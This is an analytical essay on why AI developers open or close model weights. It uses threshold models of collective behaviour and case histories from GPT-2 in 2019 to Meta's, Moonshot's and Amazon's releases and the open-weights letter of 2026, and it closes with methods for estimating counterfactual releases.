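Some developers are hard to crowd out because a competitor's stronger model doesn't serve their purpose. Llama could not replace Apertus for a researcher who needs to know every training dataset, and Nvidia may still want an open model designed around its own hardware. Developers that release weights mainly for attention are the easiest to crowd out, since the best open model gets most of it.

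Reactive openness starts when a developer demonstrates a capability but withholds the weights. People who dislike depending on that company then have a model to reproduce and a grievance that helps them recruit, as EleutherAI's volunteers had when they set out to build a free counterpart to GPT-3. Commercial challengers may also respond, because the best open equivalent will attract users who want the capability without the restrictions. An individual could do the same. In one of Partnership on AI's scenarios, a laboratory publishes only the parts of its work that it considers safe, and a student reverse engineers the rest and makes it public.

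Open developers usually match a closed model eventually because they are working on the same problems, so their releases can easily be mistaken for reactions to it. An open release counts as a reaction only if it happened because the earlier model was closed, and its makers would have published nothing similar if that model had been open. A project founded shortly after the closed release with the declared aim of reproducing it is a good candidate, but an established company's next scheduled model is not.

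Crowding out and reactive openness both mean that a major developer's open releases substitute for other people's. If these effects are strong, keeping a model closed delays open access less than one would expect, because someone else releases an open model instead. A major developer's release could then lead to fewer independent releases and still leave the public better supplied with open models.

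### A threshold model with ten firms

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) provides a simple way to work out how much depends on one firm. It models decisions, such as joining a riot or a strike, that become more attractive as more people make them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does, so someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if no one else has.

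Suppose each of ten developers will open its models once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The developer with a threshold of 0 goes first, which leads the developer with a threshold of 1 to follow. Those two releases are enough for the next developer, and so on until all ten have opened their models. If the first developer keeps its models closed, the other nine do too.

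| Thresholds of the ten firms | Firms that open | Firms that open if one first mover stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 … 8 | 10 | 9 |

In the table's middle row, one firm's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first mover still opens, but no other firm is willing to be second. An observer might conclude that the ten firms in the first row believed in openness and the ten in the middle row did not, although nine of the ten have the same thresholds in both rows. Granovetter warns against inferring the norms of a group's members from the group's behaviour in this way.

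In the last row, two firms would release open weights even if no other firm did. If either stays closed, the other sets off the same sequence, and all the remaining firms still release theirs. Whether a major developer's decision changes what others do therefore depends on how many other firms would have started without it.

Even then, the missing release causes a delay. If firms decide in rounds and there are two first movers, two more firms join each round and all ten are open by the fifth. With only one first mover, a single firm joins each round and the last opens in the ninth. A major developer's release can therefore give people access to some models much earlier, even if it doesn't change who eventually publishes.

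A respected firm's release may influence others more than an ordinary firm's. Granovetter allows for such differences by giving friends more weight than strangers. Suppose a major developer has a threshold of 0 and nine other firms have thresholds of 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If every release counts equally, only the major developer releases its weights. If its release counts as three, the firms with thresholds of 3 go next, and all the others follow.

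Granovetter also shows that average attitudes are a poor guide to how a group will behave. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds are normally distributed around an average of 25, about six people join in as long as the thresholds are fairly similar. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, nearly everyone joins, because enough people have low thresholds to start the process. A cascade would therefore still be possible if a survey found AI companies lukewarm about openness on average.

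Real outcomes are probably less sensitive to exact thresholds than these examples suggest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity. For example, a developer that opened a model for its own reasons could restart a sequence of releases that had stalled.

A threshold could reflect competition or caution about misuse rather than a norm. Partnership on AI describes "evented release", in which researchers hold their work back until something changes, such as another group coming close to publishing something similar. A developer that waits for another group in this way has a threshold of about 1 and might never feel any pressure to be open.

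The industry in 2026 looks more like the last row of the table than the first. Nvidia, Ai2 and several Chinese developers each have their own reasons to publish, so if any one of them stopped, the rest would probably continue. The case for a decisive first mover is stronger for 2023, when few companies had published a large language model that others could freely use. It is also stronger for frontier models than for small ones.

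### What each channel predicts

A leader's return to closed models is especially informative because the channels predict different reactions to it. In the first row of the threshold table, if firms respond to how many others are still opening their new models, the leader's withdrawal leaves the firm with a threshold of 9 with only eight others, so it closes too. That leaves the firm with a threshold of 8 with only seven, and the closures continue until no firm is open. Granovetter calls this a reverse bandwagon. In the last row, by contrast, no other firm closes.

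Bikhchandani and colleagues explain why some practices are easier to reverse than others. A small piece of news can overturn behaviour that rests on copying, because everyone knows it began with very little evidence. Behaviour survives small shocks when people enforce it through disapproval, or when it becomes more beneficial as more others do it. Developers that merely copied a leader should therefore stop releasing open weights soon after the leader does, while those under pressure from staff and users should keep releasing them.

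The table lists what each channel predicts. The timings are rough inferences from how long it takes to persuade people, adapt a model or train a new one. A single release can work through several channels at once, so no single column is enough to identify the cause.

| Channel | Who follows | How soon | Stated reasons | If the leader closes again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Unsure developers, usually smaller than the leader | Within months, faster as more firms join | The leader's example and success | Most followers soon close too |
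| Persuasion | Committed developers, then others with few internal advocates | Slowly, then quickly after a tipping point | Duty, freedom, science | Before the tipping point, the effort stalls; after it, most stay open and criticise the leader |
| Expectations | Developers that rely on the same users, recruits or funders | Gradually, over a year or more | What customers and staff want | Most stay open and may attract the leader's staff and users |
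| Competitive response | Similar firms that are losing their lead | Within weeks or months if a model is ready | Customer choice, keeping up | Firms stay open until the leader's old model is out of date, then some close |
| Cheaper inputs | Developers that lacked money or expertise | Within weeks for derivative models, longer for new ones | Credit to the leader's code or weights | Work continues on the old weights but falls behind |
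| Crowding out | Nobody; weaker developers publish less | From the next training run | Better uses for the money, or no announcement | Smaller developers return once they have trained new models |
| Reactive openness | Critics and challengers of a closed leader | As soon as they can build an equivalent | Independence, access, limits on one firm's power | The closure provokes new open projects |

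## What rivals did when major developers opened or closed their models

Many developers published weights soon after a rival did, but had probably begun training their models long before the rival's release. A later release is good evidence of influence only if the developer reversed something it had already said or begun. The clearest reversals between 2019 and 2026 were Baidu's in 2025 and Amazon's in 2026. Companies praised open models far more often than they published their own best ones.

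### OpenAI withholds GPT-2 (2019)

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It worried about fake news and impersonation and, according to RedMonk's summary, about spam and offensive or racist text. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a discussion among researchers about what they should publish. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

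OpenAI was asking researchers to give up their habit of publishing model weights. Google had released the weights of its BERT language model only a few months earlier, and few researchers had thought such a release needed defending.

A few people followed OpenAI's lead. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built a copy of the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI, because he did not want to undermine a new norm of thinking before releasing. The largest version of Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news, was at first available only to researchers who applied for it.

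While OpenAI withheld the full-sized GPT-2 in 2019, others released models of similar size. In August, two master's students at Brown University published a replica they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that anyone with that much money could do the same, so withholding the model offered little protection. In September, Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger language model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 two months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

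The attempt failed partly because it needed nearly everyone's cooperation. OpenAI had published a description of its method, and a small team could afford to follow it, so a single group that disagreed could make the model available to everyone. The expected harm also never reached a scale that would have persuaded doubters. Even Leahy's restraint ended in 2020, when he helped found EleutherAI, whose members set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3.

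Closed models became common at large companies in the years that followed. RedMonk's explanation is commercial: developers saw the chance of extraordinary growth, and a closed model created a scarcity they could charge for. OpenAI gave both revenue and the prevention of misuse as reasons for offering GPT-3 only through an API in 2020. The commercial explanation fits the later record better than a delayed success for OpenAI's norm does, since OpenAI had decided by November 2019 that GPT-2 was safe enough to publish, yet it released no more open-weight language models until 2025.

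### LLaMA leaks and Llama 2 follows (2023)

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, for researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept approving researchers' applications. In June, two American senators wrote to Zuckerberg asking how the company had assessed the risk of a leak.

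Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. A few days later, a team at Stanford described Alpaca, an instruction-following version of the smallest LLaMA model, which the team had made for less than $600. Developers could use the models they already had without any change in Meta's policy, although the licence kept law-abiding companies from selling products based on them.

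That restriction led to some of the clearest cases of reactive openness. The company Together started the RedPajama project in April to rebuild LLaMA's training data from public sources, and a group at Berkeley trained OpenLLaMA on the result. Both projects said they meant to reproduce LLaMA without its licence. MosaicML's MPT-7B, released in May, is a weaker case. MosaicML advertised that businesses could use it, unlike LLaMA, but the company also sold tools for training models and had its own reasons to demonstrate them.

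Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The leak cannot have caused the project, because training began in January, before the first LLaMA came out, according to Meta's documentation. But the leak could have affected the terms of the release. Meta had seen thousands of people use its model for four months without causing a disaster it could be blamed for, and many of them had done useful engineering work on it unpaid. However, Meta already regularly published research software and had given researchers the weights of OPT in 2022, so a more open second version was plausible even without the leak.

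Mistral planned to release open models before Llama 2 came out, although of the developers that came next it looks the most like a follower. Its founders started the company that spring and were already promising investors open models when they raised €105 million in June. They published Mistral 7B on 27 September, ten weeks after Llama 2. The first LLaMA may well explain the plan to release open models, both because it showed what small models could achieve and because two of the three founders had gained experience working on it at Meta.

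Alibaba published Qwen-7B on 3 August, 16 days after Llama 2. That was too little time to train the model, but Alibaba could have decided to release it in response. It had launched Qwen in April as a closed service, so publishing Qwen-7B may have been a change of plan. The company said it wanted to help developers and small businesses use generative AI, which a cloud provider would want regardless of Llama 2. Other Chinese developers had published models before Llama 2. Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B in March, and the start-up Baichuan released its first model in June.

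Meta's influence on design is easier to establish. Alibaba's Qwen team adopted LLaMA's approach to training, according to its technical report, and DeepSeek's first language model largely followed LLaMA's architecture. Lower development costs therefore explain more of what happened in 2023 than persuasion or imitation of Meta's release policy. The best alternative explanation for the number of new models is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. It drew money and engineers to language models worldwide, and newcomers without customers had little to lose by giving their first models away.

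Some rivals became less open once they had something to sell. In February 2024 Mistral launched Mistral Large, its strongest model at the time, without releasing the weights and with Microsoft as a distributor. Alibaba published many sizes of Qwen but sold access to its Max models. At least until 2025, Meta went furthest in applying its public position on openness to its own best models. It published even the largest version of Llama 2, and did the same with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about three months after announcing that model.

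### DeepSeek R1 and a year of releases (2025)

DeepSeek published V3 in the last week of December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 drew far more attention. According to RedMonk, Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value a week after R1's release, because investors wondered whether good models would keep needing so many chips.

Several Chinese developers published strong open-weight models in the following months, but most of them had already released weights before R1. Alibaba had been releasing Qwen weights for well over a year before it published Qwen3 in April. MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai, had opened a large model in mid-January, a few days before R1, and Lambert lists M1, in June, as its next open model. Zhipu had published weights since 2022. Moonshot is more likely to have changed its plans. It had kept its main Kimi models closed throughout 2024, and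 Kimi K2, in July 2025, was the first it opened.

Baidu publicly changed its position on open models. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had spent much of 2024 arguing that closed models were better and that open ones would fall further behind. On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1, Baidu announced that it would open its upcoming Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June. A few days later, Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models can greatly help adoption, since people are curious to try them. Baidu published ten versions on the promised date under the Apache 2.0 licence.

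Chief executives rarely name the rival who changed their mind, as Li did. But his reason was that openness had worked for DeepSeek, so he was copying a successful tactic, which isn't evidence that he had come to see openness as a duty. Baidu was also under pressure from free competitors. In the same week, it said it would stop charging for its chatbot, which suggests that it would have had to do something even if it had learned nothing about open weights. The change was also limited, since Baidu launched a stronger model, Ernie 5.0, as a closed product in November 2025.

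OpenAI changed more slowly and explained its change more cautiously. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would consider releasing weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the company's highest priority. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in the coming months, saying the company had long considered one but had put other work first.

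Some evidence supports that last claim. The Information reported in May 2023, while Llama derivatives were spreading, that OpenAI was preparing an open model, but OpenAI did not release one then. OpenAI delayed its 2025 open model, gpt-oss, twice, the second time for more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were released. When OpenAI published the model on 5 August, it stressed the value of open models made in the United States, which is at least consistent with a response to DeepSeek.

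R1 therefore seems to have led OpenAI to give an old idea higher priority. But OpenAI still kept the weights of its best model private when it launched GPT-5, which was considerably stronger than gpt-oss, two days after releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to satisfy people who wanted an open American model without doing much harm to its main business.

### Meta closes and Chinese developers carry on (spring 2026)

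Meta retreated from open weights in stages. Its Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, disappointed users. In December, sources told Bloomberg that Meta planned to keep its future language models closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026). But on 6 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually offer open versions of its new models, after keeping some parts private and checking that release would not add new safety risks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed.

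Two days later Meta launched Muse Spark. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the model as even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. People could use it in Meta's apps, but only partners Meta selected could connect their software to it.

The leading Chinese developers kept opening their models after Meta stopped, which suggests that they hadn't been doing so because Meta did. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 99 days after the launch of Meta's Muse Spark, and published the weights on 27 July, together with software for running the model efficiently (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

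Ninety-nine days is a short time in this industry, so Moonshot must have planned K3, and probably started training it, before Meta's launch. It could still have decided to keep the model closed as late as the day before release. But Moonshot had used open models to recruit staff, attract users and build a reputation, and a company does not drop such a strategy in three months because a foreign competitor has changed its own. Meta had also promised to return to open weights, so a developer that took its cue from Meta might reasonably have waited to see whether it did.

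Meta published no new flagship weights between Llama 4 in April 2025 and August 2026. Lambert's timeline of key open models has eight entries from other developers in that period, seven of them Chinese and the other OpenAI's gpt-oss. For much of this time Meta still said it supported open models, so rivals could have attributed the gap to technical problems. Even so, Chinese developers seem unlikely to have been relying on Meta's example, since it had released no new flagship weights for more than a year.

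By 2026, Chinese open releases did not depend on Meta continuing its own. That may not have been true in 2023, when there were fewer open developers and Meta's models were among the best. The Chinese companies may also have been following DeepSeek, a successful developer in their own country. DeepSeek has not closed its models, so nobody knows how the others would respond if it did.

Axios noted in April that one large Chinese developer, Alibaba, had recently kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary, and called this a reversal of strategy. Alibaba cannot have been copying Meta's Muse Spark, which had not yet launched, and it had kept most of its flagships closed since early 2025. The two companies more likely reached the same policy separately, because each had begun to see its strongest model as worth keeping from competitors.

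### Washington considers a ban and companies sign a letter (July 2026)

Kimi K3 also caused a political argument in the United States. On 20 July, four days after Moonshot announced the model, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to revive earlier attempts at a de facto ban on foreign open models (recounted in Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models. He raised the possibility of sanctions, trade blacklisting, and a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

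An association of small start-ups objected within two days, according to RedMonk. On Friday 24 July, Microsoft and Nvidia published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* with 25 signatures. The largest sellers of closed models had not signed, as Constantin (2026) pointed out that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Most of them signed within days.

| Date | Signatures | Position of the large closed developers |
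|---|---|---|
| 24 July, at launch | 25 | OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic absent |
| 25 July | 32 | OpenAI has signed |
| 27 July | Dozens more | Google has signed |
| 28 July | More than 50 | Amazon has signed |
| 2 August | 235 | Anthropic still absent |

The dates come from several reports that described the list at different times. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) already included OpenAI among 32 signatories, and TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that OpenAI had signed and Google had not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google signed during the weekend after the launch. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon was on the list by 28 July and noted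 that Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor. The figure of 235 comes from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

This was a bandwagon in a sense, but the totals exaggerate the number of independent decisions. 虎嗅网's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, notes that one of the first 25 signatories was a lobbying group founded by two of the others, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The article also says Microsoft and its allies spent almost two years preparing the letter. If so, the ban debate affected the timing of the letter more than the views of its backers.

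Altman said he hoped the United States would win in both open-source and proprietary AI, and welcomed the post in which Nvidia's chief executive shared the letter, according to 杨 in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. OpenAI signed the letter about a day later. Forlini suggests a motive that has little to do with open weights. In June, the government had effectively forced Anthropic to take two of its models off the market, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore had reason to oppose any precedent for the government deciding which models people may use.

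Signing the letter, which Microsoft published on its website, also committed OpenAI to nothing. One passage recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models for the rest. This suits companies that sell closed models, since they can agree with it and still charge for their flagship models.

Axios observed that a company's source of income generally predicted its position. OpenAI and Google were exceptions, and Axios remarked in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that their signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three still depended on. Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, so they could take the popular side without changing what they sold.

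Anthropic explained its absence in a statement by Dario Amodei on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open models and agreed with much of the letter. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop misuse, because people who want to launch attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

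One sign of a norm is which choices companies have to explain, and that had changed since OpenAI had to justify withholding GPT-2. In July 2026 Anthropic had to say why it would not sign a letter in favour of other people's models, and Forlini writes that it faced pressure to do so. Critics asked Anthropic to oppose a ban, but hardly anyone seems to have expected it to publish Claude's weights. If this was a norm, it concerned what companies should say to the government about open models, and a firm could comply without releasing anything.

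There was also evidence of a norm of caution that week. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter against premature restrictions on open models. The two positions are compatible, but they give a developer conflicting reasons when it decides about its next model.

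Moonshot published K3's weights on the Monday after the letter, despite the continuing threat of a ban. No ban followed, and Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

### Meta returns and other Western developers publish (August to December 2026)

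On 10 August, two weeks after the letter, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a family of small models, and said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta released Glimmer's weights that day, while RedMonk describes them as still to come. Zuckerberg gave a political reason for the change, telling Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

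Kimi K3 and the letter probably weren't the main reasons for Meta's return, since the plan dated from April and Axios itself linked the August announcement to that plan. Meta had also described the first Muse Spark as deliberately small, with larger models to follow, which made it a natural candidate for opening once a larger one was ready.

Meta's October releases closely matched the April plan. Meta launched its closed Muse Wonder models in the second week of the month and published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after promising to release it in the coming weeks. When Meta made that promise, Muse Spark 1.2 was its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan. By the time the weights came out, Meta had released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training.

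Kimi K3 could still have influenced the details. It gave Meta a reason to open a large model as well as the small Glimmer ones, and it made the argument about American leadership more persuasive in Washington. In its October announcement, Meta presents the model as the most capable open-weight model from the United States. It would have had little reason to limit the claim to the United States if Chinese models were not ahead.

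Two other Western developers announced open models in the same month. Reflection, an American start-up, introduced its first model, Beam, on 5 October, and Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 around the 17th. Lambert points out that Meta published its weights before either of them, although Reflection had announced first. The Next Web reported that Mistral published its weights in late October. Competition could have affected the order of publication, since a new open model gets much less attention if a better one came out the week before.

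None of the three can have begun because of the others. Reflection had raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models in the United States, and its chief executive, Misha Laskin, called DeepSeek and Qwen a wake-up call at the time. This is better evidence of influence than anything from the autumn of 2026, because the founders of a Western company named Chinese open models as their reason before they had trained their own. They feared that other countries would build on Chinese models, so they were responding to national competition as much as to lost sales. Mistral had already published Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025, and Large 4 continued that policy.

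Amazon's decision was less predictable. In late 2025 Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, dismissed the economics of open models. RedMonk quotes him as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." In July 2026 Amazon closed its artificial general intelligence laboratory, and many observers concluded that its closed Nova models were finished. On 1 December it published Ergo, a model of about a trillion parameters. Florian Brand, discussing the release with Lambert (2026) in *Podcast #21*, says nobody had expected it.

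Ergo is the nearest thing to a reversal in this episode, but it can be explained without a norm. Lambert recalls that Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model they could control and worried about long-term dependence on China. He adds that Amazon makes its own chips, so it benefits when models become cheap. Amazon also had less to lose than in 2025 because it had given up competing for the strongest closed model, so publishing a model no longer meant giving away its main product. Amazon signed the July letter, but only after the launch, and it may have been working on Ergo by then.

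The demand Amazon described could explain many of the autumn releases. American companies had come to rely on Chinese open models, and in July the government reminded them that it might cut off their access. Any developer that could offer an American or European replacement had a better market in October than in June. Chinese releases would still be part of the cause, since they created both the dependence and the political reaction to it.

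The signatories opened their own best models only where those models were not their main source of income. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, and OpenAI and Google went on selling access to their flagships. Mistral and Amazon, which had weaker positions at the frontier, published the weights of large models they had just finished. The Chinese developers, none of which had signed the American letter, split in a similar way. In November, Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model available, while Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, three months after it had published those of Qwen3.8-Max.

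## Testing what smaller developers would have released anyway

Reflection and Mistral had committed to open models before Meta returned to open weights in October 2026, so Meta's release probably had little effect on whether they released theirs. It may still have affected when they did so or how strong a model they thought they needed. To measure such effects, researchers have to estimate what each developer would have released, and when, if Meta had not returned to open weights.

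### The effect on one developer

For a smaller developer i, the effect of a major developer's release is

effect<sub>i</sub> = Y<sub>i</sub>(open) − Y<sub>i</sub>(closed)

Y<sub>i</sub>(open) is what the smaller developer releases if the major developer publishes its weights, and Y<sub>i</sub>(closed) is what it releases if the major developer does not. Nobody can observe both, because the major developer does only one. Researchers have to estimate the missing value from evidence such as what people at the firm say, an earlier trend, or the behaviour of similar firms.

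Y can stand for several outcomes, and one release can push them in different directions:

- **Whether** the developer publishes any weights within a fixed period, such as a year.
- **When** it does so. A firm that has published nothing by the end of the study has no date yet, and leaving it out would make the others look faster than they were.
- **How capable** the model is compared with the frontier at the time, since later models score higher whatever other firms do.
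- **Whether the developer trained it from scratch** or made a derivative model from someone else's weights.

Derivative models are common and can replace independently trained ones, so researchers have to count them separately. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hosting site Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning and a further 16% to models made by continuing another model's training. Four people checked by hand whether models derived from others, because the site's records lacked enough information.

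An average can also hide effects that offset each other. If a major release leads five firms to open their models and five others to cancel planned open models, the average effect on the number of open developers is zero.

"Closed" needs a definition too. A company that withholds its weights may still announce the model, describe it in a paper and sell access to it, and rivals learn from all of this. The useful comparison is with the company announcing and selling the same model on the same day without publishing the weights. Otherwise the estimate mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of learning that such a model is possible, and the latter seems to have been large for GPT-3.

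### What happened after GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study from 2022 and 2023 by Ben Cottier, is the most detailed attempt to reconstruct such a counterfactual from cases. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, consulted about 30 experts and examined nine models, including GPT-3. He classed seven of the nine as GPT-3-like, which mainly meant that training them used at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations.

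Cottier distinguished replication from incremental research. To replicate a model, a developer trains the same architecture from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's test scores. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and kept the weights private. The first successful deliberate replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months later. In the meantime, other developers produced nine GPT-3-like models through incremental research, but none of them made the weights widely available. So by early 2022, quite a few large companies could train such a model, but hardly any were willing to publish one.

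The 23-month figure favors Meta because it counts OPT-175B as a replication of GPT-3. OPT-175B only just qualified, since it scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests and only approved researchers could download it. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely a good deal weaker than GPT-3 overall. By a stricter standard, the public waited longer than 23 months for an open equivalent.

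Cottier treats OPT-175B, BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B as a reaction to closed models. Meta complained in its OPT paper that restricted access was holding back research on problems such as bias, and BigScience presented BLOOM as a way to let more than a few industrial laboratories fully use large models. These developers gave closed access as their reason, which is better evidence that they were reacting to closed models than the release dates alone would be.

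Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3, so it would probably have had little left to do if OpenAI had published the model. BigScience might well have gone ahead anyway, because it trained BLOOM on dozens of languages, whereas GPT-3 was trained mostly on English.

### How publication choices moved the dates

Cottier also estimated how much particular publication choices had sped up or delayed later projects. Hyperparameters, in the table's first row, are settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step.

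| Publication choice | Project affected | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks sooner | 0 to 6 weeks |
| OpenAI withheld its training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months later | 1 to 6 months |
| OpenAI withheld its training code | OPT-175B | 2 weeks later | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Nobody offered a large enough dataset and the code to prepare it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks later | 1 to 10 weeks |
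| OpenAI made GPT-3 known at all | Larger language models at Google and DeepMind | 6 months sooner | 1 to 18 months |

These figures are informed guesses, and the intervals express Cottier's own confidence. For the two-month figure for GPT-NeoX-20B, he started from the time EleutherAI's volunteers spent working on their code, December 2020 to February 2022, and judged that ready-made code would have saved them well over a month. Meta's log of the OPT project covers only about 11 weeks, and its engineers needed less help. The numbers are slightly inconsistent even within the study, as the summary from Rethink Priorities puts the benefit of the published hyperparameters at one month instead of two weeks.

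Smaller teams gained more from published code than Meta did, which fits the idea that open releases help most where money and expertise are scarce. Cottier thought publishing the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM would do little to speed up the development of more advanced models, because the leading developers had already moved past them. He expected it to speed up progress on particular applications by about half a month.

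The largest effect in the table comes from news that a model existed. Cottier estimated separately how far GPT-3 had arrived ahead of expectations, using three methods:

1. The average trend in the amount of computing used for training pointed to June 2022, 25 months after OpenAI's paper.
2. The largest models often used about ten times as much computing as the trend. Allowing for this moved the expected date to July 2020, only two months after the paper.
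3. One researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in the same direction about 12 months early.

He weighted these methods 30%, 50% and 20%, so the combined estimate was 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. The result depends heavily on the weights, because the individual methods give answers from 2 to 25 months. Anyone estimating what would have happened without a particular open-weight release would face the same difficulty, and would also have to predict a company's decision to publish.

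### Ability and willingness

A developer publishes a model only if it can build one and is willing to release it. Suppose a small developer has a 50% chance of being able to train a competitive model and, if it can, a 40% chance of publishing the weights, so the chance of an open release is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If a major developer's published code and weights raise the chance that the small developer can train the model to 80%, the chance of a release becomes 32%. If a new norm instead raises its chance of publishing a model it can train to 64%, the result is also 32%, so a researcher who only counts releases can't tell whether small developers became more able to build models or more willing to publish them.

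EleutherAI's case shows how hard it is to separate a lack of computing from a lack of skill, even with the participants' help. Its best model in Cottier's study, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3, which Cottier blamed on limited access to chips. EleutherAI relied on free computing from Google and then from CoreWeave, a cloud company that had a limited budget during a chip shortage. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, put the chance that the team had the necessary skills and lacked only the computing at 40% to 50%, which Cottier considered overconfident.

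Another EleutherAI participant, however, commented that the group could have trained a GPT-3 equivalent and had partly chosen not to. If so, a researcher who blamed the project's failure on a lack of chips would have wrongly predicted the effect of more chips. But people have reasons to describe a limit as a choice, so the comment would be more convincing if someone had written down the group's intentions at the time.

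AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, is a clearer case because it had already built its model. According to research by Toby Shevlane that Cottier cites, AI21 trained a model similar to GPT-2 and held it back to match OpenAI's release schedule, even though it did not think the risks justified the delay. The company said it waited out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". AI21 could have published earlier and would have been willing to, so OpenAI's policy caused the delay. This is unusually direct evidence of norm diffusion, though the norm that spread was one of caution.

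Developers also copied OpenAI's way of keeping a model closed. After OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, AI21 did the same with Jurassic-1 and the Chinese company Inspur with Yuan 1.0. Both had commercial reasons, which makes it harder to tell whether they were following a norm.

### How the forecasts turned out

Cottier's published forecasts allow a partial check on his understanding of developers' behaviour. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average. The forecast was right about the leading models. In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training method, although developers had published such details in all of Cottier's cases. OpenAI published weights again with gpt-oss in August 2025, but *Openness in AI and downstream governance* classes that model as lightweight.

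He was 65% confident that Google would publish fewer of its best language models, and its Gemini models have stayed closed. He also expected developers to keep publishing models in response to closed ones for at least five years. This depended partly on a 70% chance that someone would stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately share the results. He suggested Meta might do this. Four years later the prediction still holds, though mainly because of Chinese companies.

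Cottier knew of no case in which someone had leaked a GPT-3-like model, though he expected the incentive for theft to grow. LLaMA leaked in March 2023, a few months after he finished writing and sooner than his study had suggested.

This is a good record, but it supports his description of what developers do more than his explanation of why they do it. Open releases could have continued because people resented closed models, or because companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot found open releases profitable. Either cause would make the forecast come true, but the two imply different answers about what smaller developers would have released anyway.

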